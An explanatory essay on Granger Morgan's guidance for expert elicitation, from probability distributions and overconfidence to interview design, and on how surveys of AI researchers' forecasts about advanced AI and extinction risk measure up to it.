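# Granger Morgan's guidance on expert elicitation and what it implies for surveys of AI researchers

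## What expert elicitation is and when to use it

Expert elicitation is a structured process for obtaining experts' carefully reasoned judgments about an uncertain quantity, often as probability distributions. Analysts use it when a government or company must make a decision before scientists have settled the relevant facts, such as how far the planet will warm or how many deaths a power plant's emissions will cause. M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University has published such studies since 1978, first on air pollution from coal-fired power plants and later on climate change, forests, ocean circulation, solar power and small nuclear reactors.

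In 2014 Morgan published guidance on the method, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Morgan recounts in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* that the paper came about after an editor who had handled Morgan's study of reactor costs said PNAS was getting too many questionable elicitation papers and asked for a commentary. Morgan's examples come from climate science, energy and health risk. Surveys that ask AI researchers when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be also collect experts' probabilities, but applying the guidance to them extends it beyond those fields.

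### Subjective probability and the cumulative distribution

Experts in an elicitation give subjective probabilities. A subjective probability measures how strongly a person believes something, given all the evidence that person has. Morgan (2006), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, writes it as P(X|i), where X is the uncertain event and i is the person's state of information. P may change when i changes, and two people with different information can give different probabilities for the same event without either being wrong.

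The older, "frequentist" reading defines probability as the share of a very long run of trials in which an event occurs. Morgan and seven co-authors contrast the two readings in *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty in Decisionmaking*, a 2009 report for the U.S. Climate Change Science Program (CCSP). Their example is the claim that a candidate has an 80% chance of winning the next congressional election in some district. A strict frequentist cannot interpret this claim, because that election happens only once. Most questions that policymakers ask experts are also about one-off events.

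Subjective probabilities still have to obey rules. Someone who gives an event probability p must give probability 1 − p to its not happening, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events occurs must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. When there is plenty of data on a stable, repeating process, a person's probabilities should also match the data. For example, someone who has all the past arrival times of the morning bullet train from Kyoto to Tokyo would do best to use the fraction of past trains that were on time as the probability that the next one will be.

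For a quantity, rather than a yes-or-no event, experts usually give a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that the true value is at or below each possible value. In symbols, F(x) = P(X ≤ x | i). In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a February 2014 talk that drew on the PNAS paper, Morgan builds such a curve for a colleague's midday drive to the airport in normal traffic. The colleague puts the shortest possible time at 25 to 30 minutes and the longest at 65, and gives a probability of 0.98 that the drive will take less than 60 minutes and 0.65 that it will take more than 40. The curve therefore starts to rise from zero somewhere between 25 and 30 minutes and reaches 0.35 at 40 minutes, 0.98 at 60, and 1 at 65. The probability that the drive will take between 40 and 60 minutes is the difference between the curve's heights at those times, 0.98 − 0.35 = 0.63. The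 steeper the curve, the more confident the expert is about the value.

An expert's answer is meaningful only if the question is precise. Morgan's "clairvoyant test" is whether someone who knew the whole future could answer the question without asking what it meant. "The retail price of gasoline in 2008" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know where, at what time of year and for which octane. The quantity must also have a true value. In their 2009 report, Morgan and his coauthors therefore exclude a decision maker's own choices, such as how heavily to discount future costs. Such choices can be appropriate or inappropriate, but they have no true value for an expert to estimate.

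### The conditions for using it

Taken in order, Morgan's conditions form a test that a question has to pass before anyone approaches an expert, and the first condition is timing. In the 2014 talk, Morgan says elicitation can give valuable guidance when a decision is due much sooner than the additional science could be finished. Otherwise, the right course is to do the science. In *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) similarly call formal elicitation one of the few options in their field when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

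If the decision cannot wait, the analyst has to ask whether the best existing research would already answer the question. Morgan writes in the PNAS abstract that elicitation should build on the best available research and analysis, and is justified only when knowledge will still fall short after that. For example, San Diego has 145 years of rainfall records, so an analyst who assumes the climate stayed stable can draw the distribution of annual rainfall from the data without an expert. But only two of those years had more than 60 centimetres of rain, so an analyst interested in extreme years has to supplement the record with a model or physical theory, and turn to expert judgment where theory is also insufficient.

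The hardest condition is that some people must have predictive expertise on the topic, meaning knowledge that makes their forecasts informative. Morgan says in the talk that on many topics, even extensive knowledge gives little or no basis for prediction. Morgan becomes more doubtful as questions move from matters of fact that rest on empirical science and well-validated models towards outcomes that depend on how individuals and societies behave.

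CCSP's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a review draft of a chapter of the later report, gives one reason for the doubt. Scientists generally take the physical parameters of the climate to be constant, so evidence about them accumulates, but social, economic and technological factors can change and depend on one another. The draft advises less confidence in estimates of future socioeconomic outcomes because the twentieth century differed in important ways from the nineteenth, and the twenty-first can be expected to differ again.

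Climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth's surface eventually warms after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles, is a suitable subject for expert elicitation. Governments have to set emissions policy before researchers can determine the value precisely. Many models and measurements are available, but they are consistent with a wide range of values. The quantity is physical, and climate scientists know what their models predict and where those models are weak.

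A question about the average price that U.S. power plants will pay for coal in a named year two decades away is precise enough, because a clairvoyant could answer it. But the price depends on what regulators, mine owners, electricity users and the makers of rival technologies will do. Morgan does not apply the criterion to this question, but his group has studied the record of energy forecasts and found that forecasters did quite well on some quantities and very poorly on others. Lynn Kaack, a doctoral student in the group, found that realistic ranges around the U.S. government's coal forecasts were considerably wider than the spread of the government's own scenarios. This record is a poor basis for asking coal experts for a probability distribution twenty years out. For long-range energy projections, Morgan suggests "bounding analysis", in which analysts list every development that could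 push the quantity high or low, then put the lists through repeated criticism.

Many questions neither clearly meet nor clearly fail this criterion. Morgan has elicited judgments on the future of solar technology and the cost of small modular reactors, both of which depend partly on markets and policy. In the talk, Morgan treats the criterion as a matter of degree and sets no cut-off. The more a question depends on human behaviour, the more evidence an analyst should want that anyone can forecast it.

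### Elicitation as a cheap substitute

Morgan warns most directly against treating elicitation as a low-cost, low-effort alternative to serious research and analysis, and writes in the PNAS abstract that "it is neither." In the 2006 talk, Morgan said that it takes several months to develop and test a protocol, the script of questions and materials for the interviews, and that each interview takes several hours. Morgan added that attempts to speed this up almost always lead to shoddy results.

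Expert elicitation can make thin evidence look stronger than it is, which is a more serious problem than its cost. Experts weigh evidence that already exists, and their answers add no new measurements. A neat probability curve drawn from those answers can hide how little evidence the experts had.

Elicitation can complement research by showing where more research would be useful. In the early 1980s, Morgan's group asked nine atmospheric scientists how sulfur pollution changes and settles as it drifts from a power plant, and asked health experts how much harm the resulting particles do. People were arguing a great deal about the atmospheric science at the time. But when the group combined the answers, uncertainty about the health effects completely dominated the estimate of deaths, so settling the atmospheric questions would have done little to narrow that estimate.

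### Why "likely" is not enough

Many scientific panels have given their answers in words instead of numbers. Morgan objects that the same word means different things to different people, and to the same person in different settings. Verbal summaries can also hide disagreement about how a process works.

Morgan demonstrated the problem with the executive committee of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Science Advisory Board. New EPA guidelines on cancer risk were to use phrases such as "likely" and "not likely", and Morgan asked the committee's members what probabilities they attached to these phrases when judging whether a substance causes cancer in humans. The lowest probability that members would still call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000, and the highest they would call "not likely" varied by a factor of more than 100,000. The two ranges overlapped, so some members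 used "likely" for probabilities that others called "not likely". The non-technical summary of the 2009 CCSP report gives a narrower spread for "likely" among fourteen respondents, from just under 1 in 10 down to about 1 in 1,000. Even with that narrower spread, a regulator who read "likely" could not have known what risk the committee meant.

However, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz reviewed 20 studies of such expressions in 1990 and found the averages fairly stable, with "likely" at about 0.69. When they asked science writers what "likely" meant, the median was 0.71, and half of the answers fell between 0.63 and 0.78. They proposed a common code that would map words to numbers. Psychologists who commented on the paper replied that context makes a general code infeasible. The EPA exercise supports their objection, because participants disagreed widely about what "likely"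 meant when the subject was cancer, even though it means about 70% in general use.

A panel can keep using words such as "likely" to express probability if it defines them numerically. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2001, when it defined "likely" as a probability of 0.66 to 0.9, and the team behind a U.S. national climate assessment gave numbers to five probability words at Morgan's insistence. Health regulators were slower to quantify uncertainty. In 1997 a presidential and congressional commission on risk assessment advised against the routine use of quantitative uncertainty analysis.

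### Can single probabilities hold an expert's uncertainty?

Asking experts for numbers assumes that they have numbers to give, but only five of the seven health experts in Morgan's sulfur study were able to give probabilistic estimates. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption experimentally.

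They started from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A holds five red and five blue balls. Urn B holds ten balls, red and blue in unknown proportion. Many people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, which implies that they give red a probability of 0.5 in both. Yet when offered a bet on red, they prefer to draw from urn A, which implies that they think red is more probable there. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. These people dislike betting on unknown odds, a preference that decision theorists call ambiguity aversion.

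Millner and colleagues applied the same test to climate sensitivity. They used standard methods to elicit the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 29 climate scientists' distributions, then offered the scientists bets. A scientist whose median was 3°C, for example, chose between winning $50 if the true value was higher and winning $50 if it was lower. If she was indifferent, she then chose between the bet on a higher value and a bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls. By her own account, both bets had a one-half chance of winning, so a firm preference for either would contradict the distribution she had just given. Similar bets tested the other two percentiles.

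Five of the 29 scientists (17%) contradicted their own climate distributions at least once, and nine (31%) showed ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's original urn problem. Three of those nine also contradicted their distributions, compared with two of the other twenty. Millner and colleagues concluded that ambiguity in the scientists' knowledge was causing the contradictions, and they expected more ambiguity for less studied quantities.

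The statistical evidence is weak because it rests on five people, two of whom had shown no aversion to unknown odds in the urn task. The link between the two tasks is not significant at the usual 5% level (P = 0.083). It is stronger when only bets at the 95th percentile are counted (P = 0.045), which fits the theory that temperature records constrain high values of climate sensitivity least.

In elicitation's defense, 24 of the 29 scientists never contradicted their stated distributions. Morgan and his colleagues had also answered Ellsberg's general point in the 2009 report, three years before the experiment. They argued that ordinary probability can handle deep uncertainty if analysts accept very wide distributions, or several plausible ones side by side. The experiment seems to weaken the case for wide distributions, because scientists with wide ranges were no more prone to contradiction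 than those with narrow ones (P = 0.574). With a sample of 29, this result is only suggestive, but it counts against the idea that a wider curve captures ambiguity. Morgan and his colleagues were also wary of assigning probabilities to probabilities. In the 2008 CCSP draft, they wrote that people who want to do so usually imagine a "true" probability waiting to be found, when a probability is already a statement of uncertainty.

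In practice, the two sides disagree less than their dispute suggests. Millner and colleagues think that elicitations contain useful information, and they propose their bets as an additional check. They would use looser formats, such as ranges of probabilities, only if the bets first showed that single probabilities fail. Both sides also accept that the quality of the experts' knowledge should affect how policymakers use the answers. When knowledge is this uncertain, Morgan and his co-authors recommend policies that give acceptable results across many possible futures, rather than the one that scores best on a single probability distribution.

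## Choosing the experts and running the interview

Once a question has passed Morgan's test, the organisers choose the experts, write and test the protocol, and then hold the interviews. In *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, Knol and colleagues divide the process into seven steps, from characterising the uncertainty to reporting the answers, and choose the experts before designing the protocol. They add that organisers often have to revise earlier steps.

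### Covering every school of thought

Morgan wants to know the range of responsible expert judgment in a field, not to mirror a population as a pollster does, so the panel has to include people from every major school of thought. A small random sample often misses minority views. If 5% of a field hold some view, a random sample of 14 people will include none of them about half the time (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49).

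When organisers pick panellists for their views, a head count of the panel is a poor measure of how common those views are in the field. If 10 of 14 panellists agree, it does not follow that about 70% of their colleagues do, because the organisers may have invited several of the 14 to represent minority positions. The organisers also decide which positions count as responsible. Morgan's group relied on its own judgment and its reading of the literature, though more formal selection methods exist.

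*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reviews 16 sets of guidelines and finds agreement on panels of 5 to 10 experts. For health care, it recommends choosing people who know the subject well over people with training in probability and statistics, so the interviewer must supply the statistical skill.

Different experts can also answer different parts of a problem. For *Health Opportunity Costs*, an elicitation to inform health policy, researchers first questioned clinicians from key disease areas. They then gave the clinicians' answers to policy specialists, who considered them before making their own judgments.

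### Writing and testing the protocol

Organisers often want more from an interview than probability distributions. They may also want the expert's account of what is known in the field and how certain that knowledge is. Morgan says that a good protocol needs several rounds of work on format and wording. According to the abstract of *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, this testing is meant to help experts consider all the relevant knowledge systematically. The guidelines that Bojke and colleagues reviewed agree that organisers should run a pilot, ask experts for the reasons behind their numbers, and break variables into smaller quantities that are easier to observe.

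Breaking variables down helps because experts often know what they see at work much better than they know a model's parameters. One Dutch team was modelling how Campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, spreads in chicken-processing plants. Experts could not put reasonable values on the model's coefficients. According to Knol and colleagues, the team instead asked for distributions of quantities the experts were familiar with, then worked backwards to the coefficients using probabilistic inversion.

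When experts disagree about which model is right, a distribution for one parameter would hide the disagreement. Morgan recommends the work of John Evans and colleagues, who asked health experts in the 1990s about the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde. The experts used probability trees, in which each fork separates competing accounts of how the body handles the chemical or how the chemical then causes damage. The expert gives each branch a probability, and multiplying along a path gives the probability of a complete model. For example, an expert might give 0.6 to one account of how the body handles formaldehyde and, if that account is right, 0.5 to one account of the damage. The combination then has a probability of 0.3.

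Morgan's group interviews experts one at a time. The 2009 report for CCSP explains that social interactions in a group may discourage people from discussing extreme views.

### Reviewing the evidence before asking for numbers

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works well only when a person's memories are a fair sample of the world. The CCSP report describes a 1978 experiment in which Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues told well-educated Americans that 50,000 people died each year in motor vehicle accidents, then asked them to estimate deaths from other causes. They underestimated deaths from stroke, which are common but rarely make the news, and overestimated deaths from botulism, which are very rare but get extensive coverage.

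Detailed scenarios can mislead in a similar way. Morgan argues that adding detail to a scenario makes it seem more probable and makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. Each added detail can lower the scenario's probability but never raise it, since two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is alone.

To reduce the effect of availability, the interviewer reviews the evidence with the expert before asking for any probabilities. Morgan's group often uses cards for this. Before the visits, it works with the experts to prepare cards that each name one factor that might affect the quantity. It includes blank cards so that an expert can add, change or combine factors. In the interview, the expert discusses the factors and then sorts the cards twice, first by how strongly each factor influences the quantity and then by how much it contributes to uncertainty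 about the quantity.

The two orders can differ greatly. In Morgan's example of a colleague's drive to the airport, distance strongly affects the driving time but adds nothing to the uncertainty, because the colleague knows the airport is 30 miles away. Traffic might rank below distance in the first sort but at the top in the second. The expert can then concentrate on the main sources of uncertainty when giving probabilities.

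Morgan also brings a second interviewer to most elicitations, usually a postdoctoral researcher or other junior colleague who has recently done a systematic literature review. This person has no reputation or professional stake in the field yet, and so has little reason to defend one side. When an answer seems to conflict with a research group's work, the junior colleague points this out. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows the work but discounts it, perhaps because of doubts about how the group calibrated its instruments. The expert then keeps the same answer, but the organisers learn the reason for it.

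### Asking for the probabilities

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number and adjust too little. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. The true figure was 35 percent. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

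Lichtenstein's team found a similar effect when it told one group that 50,000 people a year died on the roads and another that about 1,000 a year died from electrocution. The group given the electrocution figure made systematically lower estimates for the other causes of death.

An expert's best guess can also act as an anchor, so interviewers normally don't begin by asking for it. Morgan's airport example shows the order of questions he uses instead. He first divides the trip into getting to the car, driving, and getting from the car to the gate, and asks only about the drive. The question is limited to normal traffic, with no major accidents, ice storms or presidential motorcades. These conditions make the question precise but exclude some of the worst delays, which a traveller deciding when to leave would have to allow for separately.

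Morgan first asks for the longest time the drive could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that led to a missed flight. Morgan then asks whether it could take even longer in normal traffic. The colleague supposes it might take 65 minutes and agrees to make that the maximum.

When Morgan asks for the shortest time, the colleague by now expects a challenge and works the answer out aloud. The speed limit is 55 miles per hour but everyone drives at 60, so 30 miles takes 30 minutes. The colleague sometimes drives a bit faster, and so answers "between 25 and 30 minutes".

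After establishing both ends of the range, Morgan asks for the probability that the drive will take less than 60 minutes (0.98), then the probability that it will take more than 40 (0.65). These answers put the cumulative distribution at 0.98 at 60 minutes and 0.35 at 40.

Morgan would ask about other times until the points traced out a full curve, but these answers already show how far off the first one was. A straight line between the points at 40 and 60 minutes reaches 0.5 at about 45 minutes. By this rough estimate, the drive has about an even chance of taking longer than the time the colleague first gave as the maximum.

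Morgan asks for the best estimate last. If the colleague had given it first, the later answers would probably have stayed too close to it, and the curve would have been too narrow. The maximum and minimum can also act as anchors, but they should pull the other answers outwards. But the colleague's first maximum was still 20 minutes too low, which is why the interviewer has to press the expert on the extremes.

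### How overconfident people are

Morgan attributes overconfidence to these heuristics. Someone who overlooks some possibilities, or stays too close to a first number, will give a range that is too narrow.

Psychologists measure overconfidence by asking people for distributions on quantities with known values, such as the distance between two places. The "surprise index" is the percentage of true values that fall below the 1st percentile or above the 99th percentile of those distributions. It should be 2%. Morgan summarises 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, and the CCSP report puts the observed index between 5% and 50%. The distributions were also too narrow in the middle. The true value should fall between a person's 25th and 75th percentiles half the time, but typically did so only 20% to 40% of the time.

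*Deliberation in Guesstimation*, a newer experiment, had a similar result. After the researchers separated out the errors participants shared, the remaining variation in the answers was still much larger than the uncertainty participants had reported.

Morgan uses the history of physics to show how specialists perform in their own subject, which laboratory questions about familiar quantities do not show. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old published values of physical constants with the best modern ones. Expert groups had recommended values for the speed of light with error ranges that were supposed to cover every source of uncertainty, but for about 25 years in the first half of the twentieth century, those ranges did not include today's value.

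The ranges extended one standard deviation either side of the recommended value, so even well-calibrated ranges would miss about a third of the time. Successive recommendations also drew on some of the same measurements, so 25 years of misses amount to far fewer than 25 independent failures. However, Henrion and Fischhoff found similar results for Planck's constant, Avogadro's number, and the charge and mass of the electron. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for all these results, although they aren't fully independent because physicists calculated some of the constants from one another.

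### How well the remedies work

The evidence that people are overconfident is much stronger than the evidence that interviewers can correct their overconfidence. Bojke and colleagues searched for studies on five choices in organising an elicitation, including how to select experts and how to reduce bias. They found very little empirical evidence for or against any option, and described others' conclusions as generally anecdotal. One example is the advice to ask for the lower bound, upper bound and median separately, because people who give a range in a single step tend to think of only a few salient possibilities. This advice is plausible and close to Morgan's practice, but it has little experimental support.

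Agreement among guidelines is weak evidence too, since their authors may have adopted the same customs. Bojke and colleagues assumed that advice was best practice where all the guidelines agreed on it.

Bojke and colleagues also ran randomised experiments with a design that could test the remedies, but they didn't test card sorting or challenges from a junior colleague. Participants saw simulated results of medical treatments, so the researchers could calculate which distribution the data justified and compare it with the one each participant gave. They divided the standard deviation of the participant's distribution by that of the justified one, so a ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence. The experiments covered two ways of recording a distribution, extrapolation to different populations, and how people revise their answers after seeing a group summary.

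There is better evidence for training, although it comes from political forecasting. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) tested a training module meant to reduce cognitive biases in a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by the U.S. intelligence community. The training took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster can improve this score by learning which events are more likely or by becoming less overconfident. The result therefore shows that brief training can help, but not how much it would widen a scientist's distribution.

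Morgan accepts that overconfidence remains a problem in elicitation, but says less formal methods have it too. His results suggest that the ranges in consensus judgments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) may often be narrower than those individual scientists give. This is a reason to prefer careful interviews to an informal panel, but the true value is still likely to fall outside an expert's range more often than the expert says.

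### Interviews with 14 climate scientists

Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face. They built the interviews around three scenarios for radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system, measured in watts per square metre. Forcing stabilises at a different level in each scenario, and the highest level is 7 watts per square metre, reached in 2200. Scientific American's *How close are we to catastrophic climate change?* put the human contribution at the time at about 1.2 watts per square metre. The high scenario was severe, but the team noted that it was within the range the IPCC considered plausible.

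The scientists ranked physical processes by how much each contributed to their uncertainty about future temperature, and gave probability distributions for the temperature change in each scenario. All 14 put cloud feedbacks first in every scenario, because clouds could either add to the warming by trapping heat or reduce it by reflecting sunlight. They disagreed about the relative importance of the other processes. The second card sort produces this kind of ranking, which a research funder can use to see where better knowledge would help most.

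The scientists gave considerably different temperature distributions. Even for a moderate increase in forcing by 2050, their median estimates of warming since 2000 ranged from 0.8°C to 1.8°C. Some of their interquartile ranges, which contain the middle half of each distribution, did not overlap. When two ranges don't overlap, one scientist gives a probability of at least 75% that warming will stay below some value, while the other gives at least 75% that it will exceed that value. Two scientists who disagree this much may both be well calibrated over many questions, since half of all true values should fall outside such ranges.

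The interviewers also asked for the probability of a "basic state change", a shift in the climate system with global consequences lasting several decades. In the high scenario, 13 of the 14 scientists gave a probability of at least 50% that the climate would undergo such a change or become irrevocably committed to one. Ten gave at least 75%, according to the news report *Scientists 'expect climate tipping point' by 2200*, and nine gave at least 90%, according to Scientific American. The scientists therefore agreed more closely on this question than on warming by 2050. But the definition leaves open how large the consequences must be, so a clairvoyant might have to ask what counts. Differences in how each scientist read the phrase could account for some of the agreement and some of the remaining spread.

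Ten of the 14 experts gave a probability above 17% that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. Zickfeld and colleagues chose 17% for comparison with the IPCC, which had given 4.5°C as the top of its "likely" range. If "likely" means a probability of about 66%, and the remaining 34% is split equally between values above and below the range, then 17% lies above it. Most of the panel therefore thought values above 4.5°C more probable than this reading of the IPCC's range implies.

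Most of the scientists also expected another 20 years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly, so the subject met Morgan's condition on timing.

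## Testing surveys of AI researchers against the guidance

The longest-running survey of what AI researchers expect is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), an online questionnaire that the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Morgan published his guidance two years before the first round.

### ESPAI's design and headline results

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of these, 2,778 (15%) responded in October 2023. AI Impacts offered each of them $50 or an equivalent reward, and the median respondent took about 16 minutes.

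To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. For questions about timing, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability, which are three points on a cumulative distribution. Two of these questions were about when machines would outperform people at all work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption.

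The table gives the years in which the respondents' averaged curves reached a 10% and a 50% chance.

| Round | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Each respondent then received one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%.

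According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines turned these results into a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but respondents were asked about a broader set of outcomes. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, the project's lead, concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the view of advanced AI among respondents to the 2024 round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

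### Sampling a field or mapping its schools of thought

Morgan picks panellists to cover the range of responsible opinion. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach, because it considers this more transparent than relying on someone's judgment of who is an expert. The two methods serve different purposes. One of Grace's aims was to test the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and a population survey is the right way to test it.

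The survey's results represent the researchers it contacted only if the people who ignored the email resemble those who answered. About 58% of respondents, roughly 1,560 people, gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. They make up 8% of those with working addresses, and readers have to infer the views of the 85% who did not answer.

AI Impacts' survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people worried about extinction had little reason to answer more often than others. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. A motivated minority is therefore unlikely to have produced the headline figure, but people who find such questions pointless may still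 have stayed away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the separate concern that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This shortfall probably had little effect on the median for extinction, since academics and industry researchers gave the same one. It would matter more to an organiser following Morgan's guidance, who would want people from the companies building the most advanced systems because they may know things others don't.

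The format departs further from the guidance than the sampling does. AI Impacts tested new questions in interviews with researchers and students, much as Morgan tests a protocol. But respondents did not review the evidence with anyone before giving numbers, and nobody challenged their answers. In 2023, 206 participants gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the time allowed for a milestone increased. Such probabilities cannot be right, because a milestone reached within 10 years has also been reached within 20. The organisers discarded 555 of these answers. An interviewer would have noticed and asked what the person meant.

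*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) comes closer to Morgan's format. It reports semi-structured interviews, held in 2025, with 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and academia. The interviewers asked how AI might automate AI research, which milestones would indicate progress, and whether AI that builds better AI could set off explosive growth in capabilities. The researchers were divided on the last question, and the interviews recorded their reasons. Those reasons help map schools of thought, but the semi-structured interviews do not produce probability distributions, as Morgan's do.

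In small studies, results can depend largely on who is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 exercise in which Ezra Karger and others asked several groups for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among the 15 specialists in existential risk.

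Self-selected respondents can differ even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey in which organisers asked people attending a talk at Harvard a slightly altered ESPAI question. Their median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for ESPAI's researchers. People who attend an event on existential risk are unlikely to be representative of any wider group, though the altered wording, the use of bands and the two years between the surveys may also explain part of the gap.

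Forecasts also vary with employment. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The gap could reflect the staff's greater knowledge of the technology or their choice to work at a company that expects it to advance quickly, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

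Public statements by individual researchers are harder still to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates of the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, with no time limit in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates answer three different questions, so their spread is weak evidence of how far the researchers disagree.

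### How much the wording changes the answer

ESPAI's design tests how question wording affects forecasts. AI Impacts gave a random half of respondents fixed probabilities, asking in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It gave the other half fixed dates, asking for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions elicit points on the same probability curve, and random assignment should make the two groups' beliefs about equal on average.

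The two versions of the question produced very different answers. The median respondent said 20 years when asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance, but said 30% when asked for the chance within 20 years.

The averaged curves show the same effect. Grace and colleagues report that the curve reached 50% after 17 years (2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years (2057) in the fixed-years group. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two. In the 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues write that they do not know which version is more accurate. Anchoring on the dates or probabilities in the question is one possible cause of the difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

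The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023. The drop is still informative, because AI Impacts used both versions in both years and found a significant shift among people who received fixed probabilities. ESPAI is therefore better evidence of a shift toward earlier forecasts than of any particular date.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is wider, at 69 years. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could not be automated. Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain the difference. But only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the word "task" does not. Respondents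 may also have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or answered about adoption rather than feasibility despite the instructions. A clairvoyant could perhaps answer both questions, but respondents don't seem to have read them as near-equivalents.

On the extinction questions, the median was 5% for AI advances causing human extinction or severe disempowerment, and 10% for human *inability to control* advanced AI causing it. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. This looks like the effect Morgan warns about, in which added detail makes a scenario seem likelier, but the answers to the two questions differed less than the medians do. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general question and 51% for the specific one, a gap that chance could produce in samples of this size.

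Estimates of very small probabilities may be especially sensitive to wording. Karger's team found that college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that the effect has been found only once and that AI researchers have more quantitative training. It adds that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This reasonably answers the idea that respondents are rounding, but it doesn't show that they would still say 5% if they saw different examples. AI Impacts could test this by giving examples to a random half of its sample.

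Organisers can also misreport the question they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In one survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would say that reality most closely matched each one. In *Introducing LEAP*, it reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. A commenter objected that the institute had not asked the experts for that probability.

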